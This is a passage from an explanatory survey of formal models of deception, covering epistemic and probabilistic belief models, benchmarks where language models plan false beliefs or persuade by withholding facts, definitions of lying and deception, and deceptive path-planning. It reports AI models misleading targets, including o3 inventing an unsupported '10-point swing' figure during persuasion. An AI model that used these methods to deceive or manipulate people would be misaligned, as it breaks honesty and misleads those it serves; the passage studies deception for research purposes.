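In an epistemic state, Ben either considers a world possible or does not. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead models a listener who gives each world a probability. The speaker can state each fact truthfully, lie about it or omit it. After hearing a message, the listener multiplies each world's probability by the chance that the speaker would send that message in that world, then rescales the results to add up to 1. He then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

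In the simplified game of Liar's Dice, this rule gives the answer that arrows could not. Heads and tails each start with a probability of 1/2. The first player always says "heads" when the coin shows heads, but only one time in three when it shows tails. Once the first player says "heads", the weights become 1/2 for heads and 1/6 for tails, so the probability of heads is 3/4.

The credulous hearer is a special case. If Ben is sure that Anna never lies or errs, the weight of tails falls to zero and he becomes certain of heads. If he was also certain of tails beforehand, both weights are zero and the rule gives no result, just as the announcement rule leaves him with no arrows. Using probabilities avoids this problem only if Ben allows at least a small chance that he or Anna is wrong, or that she is lying.

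Probabilities help a planner mainly by letting it weigh risks. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben has not looked into the box and will believe her lie. A planner that uses arrows requires the lie to work in every world she considers possible, so it rejects the lie, just as it would if the chance were 10%. With probabilities, she can compare her expected gain with her expected loss. If a successful lie gains her one euro, it is worth trying as long as being caught would cost her less than nine.

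However, the deceiver needs a way to get these probabilities. Sarkadi and colleagues take them as given, and Aitchison and colleagues needed 300 million interactions with the game in each training run to learn theirs. An epistemic state needs only a list of what each agent considers possible. It also ensures that an agent who believes several statements believes that all of them are true, which a probability threshold does not. If Ben counts as believing whatever he finds at least 90% likely, he can believe three independent statements at 95% each but not believe that all three are true, since the chance of that is only 86%.

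### Language models and questions about false beliefs

A language model such as GPT-4 learns from large amounts of text and does not keep a separate record of arrows or probabilities for each agent. Researchers mostly judge its theory of mind by its behavior, usually by giving it a short story like Sally and Ann's and asking what each character believes.

Early results changed quickly from one generation of models to the next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a study by Hagendorff (2024) in which a burglar asks an agent where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to a different room, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in 2026 and found that larger models were more sensitive to what a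 character could know. It also says that whether language models have theory of mind is contested. One reason is that a model can predict where Sally will look from the rule that people look for things where they left them, without attributing a belief to her.

Some researchers have combined language models with formal methods. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic and extra computation at answer time to improve a model's theory-of-mind reasoning. *EnactToM* uses a classical planner to check that embodied agents can complete a task without exceeding any limit on the number of messages they may send. Its example goal concerns knowledge, so reaching it creates no false belief.

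### Planning to cause a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Ann test by giving the model a list of beliefs to bring about, rather than asking it what a character believes. The model cannot tell the characters anything, so it has to control what they see. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception, just as the coin is turned over after Ben has left.

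The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, 440 of which required at least one false belief. Between them, forty people attempted the same tasks by dragging pictures on a screen. For each task, the models also read a story in which the goal had already come about and answered questions about it. The table gives the results for those 440 tasks.

| | Brought about the beliefs | Answered every question correctly |
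|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but brought about the required beliefs in only a third of the tasks. A model that understands a false belief in a story may therefore be unable to plan how to create one. Planning is harder partly because a plan must achieve all the goals at once, whereas a model can answer each question separately. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often succeeded on different tasks. It planned correctly in 74 tasks where it had answered a question wrong, and failed in 62 where it had answered every question correctly.

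People and all the models did better when the beliefs they had to create were true, because they had nothing to hide. Second-order goals were about as hard as first-order ones for people and the newer models.

These scores are already out of date, because the newest of the six models dates from September 2025. The tasks were also easier than real deception in one respect, since every character went wherever the model sent it. The human score is limited too, because it comes from one attempt per task, made only by people who had passed two practice tasks. Slater and colleagues add that a model's ability to carry out a false-belief goal does not show when it would pursue one.

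### Choosing which truths to tell

A persuader can mislead someone without stating a falsehood, but needs to know what that person already knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game they call MindGames. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name, which *Mind the Perspective* (2026) cites, applies dynamic epistemic logic to language models.)

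In the game, a persuader wants a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal has three effects, and the target does not know four of the nine. In one round, the proposals concern AI policy, and the persuader wants the target to choose A. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust, and it prefers C at first. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, the target chooses B instead. To succeed, the persuader therefore has to withhold some of the effects. The target then has no false beliefs about the effects, but it wrongly believes that A suits it best.

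The target was a program that accepted every statement as true, truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and preferences, and volunteered no information. The rules prevented persuaders from reporting false effects. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences, while in the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask about them.

Guessing rarely works in this game. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. A persuader who states n facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability:

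> (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of stating no ruinous fact. The second is the chance of stating both necessary facts, given that no ruinous fact is stated. Their product is highest for six facts, at 7.5%.

The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but only about 18% of hidden ones, which was not significantly above a 10% baseline. DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of revealed games. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models won 20% or fewer of the revealed games, and all of them did about as badly as o1-preview in hidden games.

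The models failed mostly because they didn't ask the target what it knew and wanted. People asked about all of this in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview stated 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. Hinting that it could ask questions did not help. But o1-preview won 16 of 20 hidden games when it had to choose explicitly between asking and telling on each turn, so it could use the answers when it asked.

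*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with human targets. These targets acted on preferences the researchers assigned in one experiment and on their own preferences in another. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
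|---|---|---|---|
| program | people | 22% | 29% |
| | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| people with assigned preferences | people | 35% | 34% |
| | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| people with their own preferences | people | 54% | 37% |
| | o3 | 94% | 43% |

With human targets, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its leads in the hidden condition were not statistically significant. In hidden games against people with assigned preferences, it still asked only 0.4 questions per game, while stating 4.4 facts. The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted, and some may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program kept its earlier choice.

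A detailed model of the target therefore mattered much less with people than with the program. The 94% figure is the least certain, because it comes from 18 games. The researchers had excluded 65 others in which the target's first choice did not match the preferences inferred from a survey. They concede that o3's failure against the program could have causes other than a poor theory of mind, such as difficulty planning over several steps or dealing with a partner that gives no information unless asked.

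The ban on false effects did not prevent every falsehood. In one game against the program, o3 described an effect as a "10-point swing", although the game specified only whether a proposal would increase something, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The program ignored the invented figure, but a person might have believed it.

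## When a planned false belief counts as deception

A planner with the goal ¬h ∧ B_b h looks for actions that leave Ben wrong about the coin. But people often cause false beliefs in others without deceiving them, for instance by repeating something they wrongly believe themselves. Many philosophers therefore say that deception also requires intention, and some logicians include it in their definitions, although dynamic epistemic logic describes lies without it.

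### The traditional definition of lying

According to the traditional definition in James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true.

A statement can be a lie even if it fails to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner says "in the cemetery", believing this is false, but the comrade happens to be there and the guards arrest him. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was.

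Deception requires success. It is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday or by wearing a police uniform when not a police officer.

Augustine, in *On Lying*, says that the liar's fault is the desire to deceive, but he is unsure whether every lie involves that desire. He imagines two speakers who know that robbers are waiting on a road and that their hearers distrust them. One says that there are no robbers, so that his hearer will suspect the opposite and stay away. The other truthfully says that there are robbers, so that his hearer will take the road. Augustine shows that which speaker is lying depends on how lying is defined.

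| A lie is a statement made with the will to | "No robbers", to protect | "Robbers", to harm |
|---|---|---|
| say something false | lie | not a lie |
| deceive | not a lie | lie |
| bring about falsity of either kind | lie | lie |
| say something false in order to deceive | not a lie | not a lie |

Augustine is certain that a false statement made in order to deceive is a lie, but leaves open whether anything else is.

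Some modern philosophers argue that a liar need not intend to deceive. Thomas Carson gives the example of a witness who testifies falsely because he fears the defendant. The evidence is so strong that he does not intend anyone to believe him. Carson says the witness is lying because he guarantees the truth of a statement he believes to be false. Critics reply that a witness testifying under threat guarantees nothing, or that this witness does intend to deceive. *Lying and Deception* (Don Fallis, 2010) notes that even if an intention to deceive is not necessary, the traditional definition might still capture the kind of lie that philosophers mainly care about. Anna also needs this kind of lie, since her plan fails if Ben does not believe her.

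Another dispute is about what the liar wants the hearer to believe. Mahon describes a crime boss who tells a henchman that there are no informants in his organization. The boss believes that the henchman is an informant, so he cannot hope to convince him. He only wants the henchman to think that his boss believes it. The traditional definition does not count this as a lie, so Mahon has proposed a wider one that also covers speakers who only want to seem sincere. Anna would be such a speaker if Ben had seen tails and she said "heads" only to make him think that she had misread the coin.

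### Why dynamic epistemic logic leaves intention out

Van Ditmarsch counts Anna's "heads" as a lying announcement if she believes it is tails, whatever she hopes to achieve. By this test, Carson's witness is lying, and so is someone who says something false as a joke. Thomas Aquinas also counted joking lies as lies, but few philosophers now agree.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that they do not need to model the speaker's intention when an outside voice tells the lie, because the listeners take whatever the voice says as the truth. When van Ditmarsch later added speakers with beliefs of their own, he still modelled only lies that succeed. He suggests that "intention" may partly describe the change in belief itself. On this view, saying that Anna intends to be believed partly means that her announcement is of a kind that leaves Ben believing it.

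This suits a logic meant to predict beliefs, because Ben's arrows change in the same way whether Anna wants his money, wants to tease him or is talking for someone else's benefit. But the logic cannot distinguish a false belief Anna intended from one she only foresaw. A logician could make this distinction if they gave each agent a preference ranking of outcomes, separate from the arrows for belief.

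### A logic with an operator for intention

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, write intention into the formulas. They use three operators:

- B_a p: Anna believes p;
- I_a p: Anna intends p;
- C_ab p: Anna communicates p to Ben.

Belief obeys KD45, as in the coin room. Intentions must be consistent, and an agent always believes she has the intentions she has. The three operators are enough to define several kinds of dishonesty.

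| Kind | What Anna communicates | What she believes | What she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie | p | ¬p | that Ben believe p |
| bullshit | p | neither p nor ¬p | nothing in particular |
| withholding information | not p | p | that Ben not believe p |
| half-truth | p, but not ¬q | p and ¬q, and that p will lead Ben to q | that Ben believe p and q |

In symbols, the traditional definition of a lie is C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p, which means that a tells b that p, believes p is false, and intends b to believe p. A variant for speakers like the crime boss replaces I_a B_b p with I_a B_b B_a p, which means that a intends b to believe that a believes p.

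"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying shares without knowing whether that is a good idea. If the consultant also wants the client to believe the advice, for example to earn a commission, the statement becomes "intentional bullshit". Van Ditmarsch's precondition for a bluff is likewise that the speaker does not know whether the statement is true.

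Whether Anna has lied, bullshitted, withheld information or told a half-truth depends only on her. To define deception, Sakama and colleagues add a symbol for causation, in which p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p. Deception by lying is then:

> (C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p) ⇒ B_b p

Anna deceives Ben by lying when she lies to him and, as a result, he believes what she said. The paper defines deception by intentional bullshit, by withholding information and by half-truth in the same way, but only sketches the logic of the new symbol.

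They describe deception as causing a false belief, but this formula does not require p to be false. If Anna misread the coin, said "heads" to fool Ben and happened to be right, she would have deceived him about the coin under the formula, even though his belief was true. Anna's planning goal avoids this problem because it includes ¬h.

The logic also has few rules for how one intention leads to another. If Anna intends something, she also intends whatever follows from it logically. For example, if she intends Ben to believe that the coin is old and lies heads up, she intends him to believe that it lies heads up. But if she only expects one thing to lead to another, no rule determines whether she intends the result, so she can foresee that Ben will be misled without intending it. Nor does her final goal imply that she intends the steps towards it, so a designer has to add those intentions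 by hand.

### Testing belief and intention by behavior

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adopts Carson's definition, under which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. This is slightly wider than the traditional definition because it includes deceivers who have no opinion about whether the belief is true. For example, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a traveller that it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous.

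A structural causal game is a diagram of a game, with arrows showing which variables influence which others. (These arrows are unrelated to those in an epistemic state.) The variables are chance events, the agents' decisions and their payoffs. To find out what an agent believes or intends, one changes part of the game and checks whether the agent would decide differently.

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false.
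- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision. If the effect had already been achieved, the agent would have decided differently.

A signaller deceives a target about a statement when the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, earning 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type.

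| Signaller's type and choice | Points if attacked | Points if not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack. The target is better off not attacking a signaller that defends, since nine out of ten signallers are strong.

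Suppose the signaller is weak. The tests give the following results.

1. The target does not attack, just as if it knew that the signaller was strong. Had it known the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, which is false.
2. If the target were never going to attack anyway, the weak signaller could retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, so it intends to influence the target's decision.
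3. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Its choice does not depend on its strength, so by the behavioral test it does not believe that it is strong.

All the conditions are met, so the weak signaller deceives the target.

Ward and colleagues also describe two cases that their definition excludes. In the first, one submarine honestly tells another where a minefield is, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted to influence the other submarine's course but did not intend it to have a false belief. In the second, a tennis umpire mistakenly calls a ball in. The umpire wants the player to accept the call, but believes it too.

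The war game is not a clear case of deception. Because the signaller always defends, the target learns nothing from seeing it defend and remains 90% sure that the signaller is strong. In an epistemic state, the target would still have arrows to both possibilities, so it would have no false belief. Ward and colleagues say it does have a false belief because it acts as if it were certain that the signaller is strong. The signaller has kept the target from finding out the truth, but has not changed what the target believes. Some philosophers call this deception too, though Mahon points out that it could instead be described as keeping someone in ignorance.

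### Four plans in the coin room

The definitions classify some of Anna's plans differently. In each example below, the coin is tails up, Anna knows this, and Ben starts out undecided but trusts her.

- Goal: Anna wants Ben to believe heads, and wants nothing else. She says "heads". Ben never does anything that depends on the coin.
- Means: Anna wants Ben to bet on heads so that she can win his euro. She says "heads", and he bets on it.
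- Side effect: Anna wants to win Carl's euro, so she says "heads" to him. Ben is in the room and bets on heads with somebody else. Anna knew he would, but his bet makes no difference to her.
- True statement: Anna looked into the box, saw heads, and then secretly turned the coin over. She tells Ben, "When I looked, it was heads." He bets on heads with her.

In all four cases, Ben ends up with a false belief, at least by the rules of dynamic epistemic logic. The table shows how each account classifies what Anna did to him.

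| Role of the false belief | Dynamic epistemic logic | Logic with intention | Causal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | lying announcement | lie, deception | not deception |
| means | lying announcement | lie, deception | deception |
| side effect | lying announcement | neither | not deception |
| result of a true statement | truthful announcement | half-truth, deception | deception |

The top right entry is the most surprising, because deceiving Ben for its own sake seems as clear a case of deception as any. In a causal game, however, Ben has a belief about the coin only if it affects what he does. He never acts on it here, so under the behavioral test he has no false belief and makes no decision for Anna to influence. The test is reasonable for judging agents by their behavior, but it would exclude most of the epistemic planning tasks in the research on lies, because those tasks end when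 the target holds the belief.

If Anna wants to win Ben's euro, his false belief is a means of getting him to bet. Sakama and colleagues define a "lie with an objective" for such cases, in which the speaker says something she believes to be false in order to make the hearer believe something else. In one of their examples, a woman tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She doesn't care whether he thinks she is cooking, as long as he believes she can't talk. The objective must be a belief, so the logic can represent Anna's wish that Ben *believe* he should bet on heads, but it does not separately represent what makes him place the bet. The table also assumes that the designer has stated that Anna intends Ben to believe heads, because the logic cannot derive this from her wish to win.

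Anna deceives only Carl. When she speaks to him, she has no intention about Ben, so she neither lies to Ben nor deceives him in the logic with intention. The causal test gives the same result, because Anna would still have said "heads" to win Carl's euro if Ben had already been certain to bet on heads.

Some definitions of deception include foreseen side effects. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, philosophers whom Mahon discusses, allow deception to be unintentional, so they would say that Anna deceives Ben too. An earlier definition, from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, can also count side effects, and it does not refer to belief or intention. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive a target if the agent's best strategy changes what the target does, but if the target could see the truth, the strategy would not have this effect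 and the target would act differently. In one of their examples, an AI system has an incentive to deceive a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. This definition sets a stricter standard of honesty, which they suggest may be desirable where safety is critical. However, it treats Anna's indifference to Ben in the same way as a plan against him.

Anna's true statement shows that an agent can deceive without lying. Ben concludes that the coin shows heads only because he assumes that it has not moved. Sakama and colleagues call this a half-truth. They advise agents not to lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth will achieve the same objective, because a half-truth at least tells the hearer something the speaker believes. A planner that followed this advice would prefer Anna's misleading truth to her lie. The causal definition does not rank them, because it depends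 on how Anna's action affects Ben's decision and not on whether she used false words, true words or no words.

The logic with intention classifies another kind of misleading true statement as sincere. Suppose Ben distrusts Anna, so she says "tails" to make him believe heads, like Augustine's speaker who tells the truth about the robbers. She believes what she says, so she is neither lying nor bullshitting. Nor is she telling a half-truth, because that would require her to want Ben to believe her words. Her statement meets the definition of "sincere communication", which requires only that the speaker believe what she communicates. Yet if Ben then bets on heads, the causal definition counts her statement as deception, as does Mahon's traditional one.

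### Whether a planner can intend anything

A critic may object that these definitions do not apply to planners. EFP3.0 only searches for actions that make a formula true, and it would search the same way for a plan to tell Ben the truth. The critic would say that if anyone intends Ben to be deceived, it is the person who entered the goal.

The definition in causal games suggests that we can reply by changing the task and seeing whether the planner still chooses the lie. For example, we could give the goal that Ben bets on heads to a planner that can predict his bet and always returns a shortest plan.

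| Change to the task | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| none | has Anna say "heads" |
| Ben has already bet on heads | returns an empty plan |
| Ben wants to lose his bet | has Anna say "tails" |

The planner makes Ben believe something false only when this leads him to bet on heads. When Ben wants to lose, a true belief serves the goal better, so the planner gives him one. If the planner has to win Carl's euro instead, the plan stays the same whatever Ben believes or does. The test distinguishes a means from a side effect without looking for anything like a wish inside the program. It is also easier to do on a planner than on a person, because we can rerun the program with a different input.

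The test works only if lying has some disadvantage. In the war game, a weak signaller loses a point by defending, so it would stop if defending were no longer useful. A planner that looks for the shortest plan has a similar reason to leave out an unnecessary lie. But the heuristic version of EFP3.0 sometimes returns plans that are longer than necessary, and such a plan could include a lie that serves no purpose. Ben would still be wrong about the coin, but by this test the planner would not have intended his false belief.

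The critic can answer that a thermostat passes much the same test, since it would not turn on the heating if the room were already warm. Few people would say it intends to warm the room in the way Anna intends to fool Ben. The logic of Sakama and colleagues supports a stricter view, because in it an agent who intends something also believes she intends it, and a liar believes she is lying. EFP3.0's epistemic states include agents' beliefs about the coin and about each other's beliefs, but they don't include intentions, so no agent in them can believe that she intends something.

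Ward and colleagues chose behavioral definitions to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have a theory of mind. Their test identifies which effects a choice depends on, so it can tell us whether a planner would stop misleading Ben if misleading him no longer served its goal. It doesn't establish whether the planner has intentions as people do, or whether the blame belongs to its user. They also acknowledge that behavior may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

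That difficulty is greater for agents that learn. A planner searches again whenever the task changes. Aitchison and colleagues trained their red soldier with a bonus for misleading others, and it would keep behaving the same way if they removed the bonus after training. Only a comparison with agents trained without the bonus can show whether the bonus was the reason for its behavior.

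## How this differs from hiding a goal by choice of route

So far, Anna has misled Ben through what she told him or let him see. She can also mislead him about where she is going by taking an odd route. Researchers in deceptive path-planning build planners that choose movements so that an observer who infers goals from movement guesses the wrong destination or cannot decide between several.

### A detour on a grid

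Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, introduce the problem with a convoy that is taking an important passenger to one of five destinations. An observer will send an assassin to whichever destination looks most likely. The observer expects the convoy to take a short route, and so compares two distances for each destination:

> cost difference = shortest distance from here to the goal − shortest distance from the start to the goal

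The lower the cost difference, the more probable the goal.

Suppose Anna stands at (0,0) on a grid and can move one step up, down, left or right at a time. She is going to (6,0). Ben is watching, and knows only that her destination is either (6,0) or a decoy at (0,6). The direct route takes 6 steps. Anna instead walks up to (0,4), right to (4,4), down to (4,0) and right to (6,0), which takes 14.

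| Anna is at | Steps taken | Cost difference, real goal | Cost difference, decoy | Decoy's probability, plain weights | Decoy's probability, 2017 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| (0,4) | 4 | +4 | −4 | over 99% | 98% |
| (2,4) | 6 | +2 | −2 | 98% | 88% |
| (4,4) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| (4,2) | 10 | −2 | +2 | 2% | 12% |
| (6,0) | 14 | −6 | +6 | under 1% | under 1% |

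The two probability columns differ because researchers turn cost differences into probabilities in different ways. The plain method gives each goal the weight exp(−cost difference) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, describe an observer with exponential weights of this kind. *Deceptive Path-Planning* needs only the order of the goals, so it does not fix the weights. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, do give a formula, in which X is the cost difference and β is a positive constant (1 in the table):

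> weight = exp(−βX) / (1 + exp(−βX))

If X also counts the steps Anna has already taken, this formula gives the decoy 98% at (2,4) too. All the versions rank the goals in the same order, but the choice of version matters if we say that Ben believes anything he finds at least 90% likely. With the plain weights, but not the 2017 weights, he believes at (2,4) that Anna is going to the decoy.

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. A deceptive agent "shows the false" when another goal becomes more probable than the real one, as at (2,4), and "hides the real" when the real goal is at best tied with another, as at (4,4). The last deceptive point is the last place on the route where the real goal is not yet more probable than every other goal. On Anna's route this is (4,4), after 8 of her 14 steps.

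They also work out how close to the real goal a deceptive point can be. For two goals, no point is deceptive if its distance from the real goal is less than:

> ½ × (distance between the goals + distance from start to real goal − distance from start to decoy)

Here that is ½ × (12 + 6 − 6) = 6, and Anna starts six steps from the real goal. Ben will therefore rank the real goal first for at least her last six steps whichever route she takes, just as he would if she walked straight there. In Masters and Sardina's terms, her detour deceives Ben for longer but no further toward the real goal. The detour is useful only if it helps her to delay Ben's recognition of that goal, for example if he must choose a place to wait for her before her eighth step.

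Other maps allow deception with a shorter detour. If the decoy were at (6,2), the direct route to (6,0) would also be the start of a shortest route to the decoy, and Ben could not tell which one Anna was heading for until she stopped. Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems with maps from computer games. The shortest routes had an average length of 216. Walking to a decoy first raised the average to 375, while a search that avoided every truthful step for as long as possible found routes that averaged 249.

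### The same trip as a lie

To model the trip with epistemic states, let d mean "Anna is going to the decoy". The worlds and arrows are the same as in the coin room, except that R replaces T and D replaces H. The proposition d is false in R, the actual world, and true in D.

Anna says, "I am going to the decoy." As with the lie about the coin, Ben keeps only his arrows to D. This makes the formula ¬d ∧ B_b d true before Anna moves, and she can take the direct route.

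However, nothing in this model connects Ben's belief with what he sees next. Ben will go on believing that Anna is heading for the decoy while she stands at (6,0), unless the designer adds events for her steps and specifies what he concludes from them. If the designer adds only the event "Anna stops at the real goal", with the precondition ¬d, a credulous Ben loses all his arrows when it happens. The route model avoids this gap because every step changes the distances and therefore the probabilities.

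### A goal that the route model cannot state

Ben is more likely to take Anna's words and movements at face value if he thinks she doesn't know he is there. Suppose he is hiding, and she has spotted him without his noticing. Let w mean "Ben is watching". Her goal could then be:

> ¬d ∧ B_b d ∧ B_a w ∧ B_b B_a ¬w

The goal is for Ben to believe that Anna is going to the decoy when she is not. He should also hold the false second-order belief that she thinks nobody is watching, when she believes he is.

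Anna would show that she had seen Ben if she spoke to him, so she telephones Carl instead and says "I am going to the decoy" loudly enough for Ben to overhear. The model needs five worlds to represent this situation.

| World | Anna is going to | Ben is watching | Anna's arrow leads to | Ben's arrows before the call | Ben's arrows after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (actual) | real goal | yes | R | R1, D1 | D1 |
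| R1 | real goal | yes | R0 | R1, D1 | D1 |
| D1 | decoy | yes | D0 | R1, D1 | D1 |
| R0 | real goal | no | R0 | R0, D0 | R0, D0 |
| D0 | decoy | no | D0 | R0, D0 | R0, D0 |

In both R1 and D1, Ben is watching but Anna thinks nobody is. When Ben overhears the call, he rules out R1, because in R1 Anna believes she is going to the real goal. That leaves D1 as the only world he considers possible, and in D1 she is going to the decoy and does not know about him. All four parts of the goal are therefore true in R.

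The route model produces a probability for each destination, so it cannot record what Ben thinks Anna knows. Adding "Anna has not noticed Ben" to the list of destinations would not help, because this is not a place she can get closer to.

### The two approaches compared

| | Planning with epistemic states | Planning a deceptive route |
|---|---|---|
| What the belief is about | any fact in the model, or anyone's beliefs | which goal on a list the walker has |
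| What changes it | statements, and actions that the target sees, misses or misreads | the walker's position |
| What the planner assumes of the observer | he trusts the speaker, or is unaware of a hidden action | he expects short routes and no deception |
| Nested beliefs | any order | only the observer's opinion about the walker's goal |
| Cost to the deceiver | often a single statement, plus any loss of trust | extra distance |
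| How the deception is exposed | by a later event that contradicts it, if there is one | by the walker's own steps, at the latest on arrival |
| Computation | undecidable in general | easy on a map, PSPACE-complete for classical planning tasks |

Anna's lie works because Ben expects people to mean what they say, and her detour works because he expects them to take short routes. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) includes a parameter for how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If he expects no efficiency, the agent's movements don't change how likely he thinks each goal is. No route can mislead him, so the planner takes the shortest one.

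An observer who judges only by the current position is also easier to fool than a person. Suppose Anna walks to the decoy at (0,6) and continues to (1,6) without stopping. The 2017 formula still gives the decoy a probability of 99%, though most people would realize she had just passed it. Masters and Sardina acknowledge this weakness in the strategy of visiting a decoy first.

Even so, the strategy can fool people for part of the way. Savas and colleagues showed 320 people the beginning of a route on a small grid and asked them to guess the destination. Visiting the decoy first misled people up to about the halfway point, as did the researchers' own method, which calculates how each position affects the observer's prediction. Their method produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route. In a second study, with 240 people and four possible destinations, the decoy nearest to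 the real goal lay on the way there. Visiting it first therefore meant taking the shortest route, which misled people much less than the researchers' method.

Most route planners also assume that the observer only watches. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) plans for several agents at once and replans as they move, but it still makes this assumption. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) instead considers observers who can interfere with the agent's surroundings.

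Deceiving someone with a statement takes almost no time, while Anna's detour more than doubles her journey. A tight deadline can also rule out a detour. Savas and colleagues planned trips through Manhattan using real data on traffic speeds. When the agent needed at least an 80% chance of arriving within 40 minutes, it went towards a decoy first. When the limit was 30 minutes, it took a shortest route.

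Ben may never discover a lie about the coin if nobody opens the box, but if he can watch Anna's whole walk, he will see her reach her real goal. He may grow suspicious before then. Anna's route is a shortest route to the decoy up to (0,4), but someone who wanted to reach the decoy would have no reason to turn right at that square. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives a formula that lowers the observer's confidence when the walker behaves inefficiently. After Anna's turn, an observer who used it would be less sure that she was heading for the decoy than the table suggests.

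Ben could also decide that she is lost or enjoys walking. Masters, Kaminka and Vered describe suspicion as a property of the observer rather than of the behaviour. If Anna has told Ben that she is going to the decoy, her arrival at (6,0) leaves fewer innocent explanations, because she either lied or changed her mind. The detour alone involves no false statement, which is why Cates and Sreedharan (2026), in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, classify goal obfuscation as "deceptive signaling" and not as lying.

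**How hard the planning is.** On a map, the probability the observer gives each goal depends only on the start, the current position and the goals, so a planner can calculate these probabilities for every position in advance. When Masters and Sardina's search calculated them along the way instead, it took about a thousand times as long as visiting a decoy first. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) shows that in classical planning, where a "route" can be any sequence of actions, recognizing goals by cost differences is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. It is therefore decidable, unlike epistemic planning in general.

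### Whether route planning is purely behavioural

The distinction between epistemic planners, which work with beliefs, and route planners, which work with behaviour, is not strict. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) come closest to a purely behavioural account in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, which extends deceptive path-planning to other tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They consider belief and intention problematic notions for machines, and prefer to define an agent as deceptive if its behaviour has the potential to mislead.

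Under their definition, an action is truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal. Any other action is deceptive. Applying this test requires knowing the agent's goal and the costs of its actions, but not who is watching or what they think.

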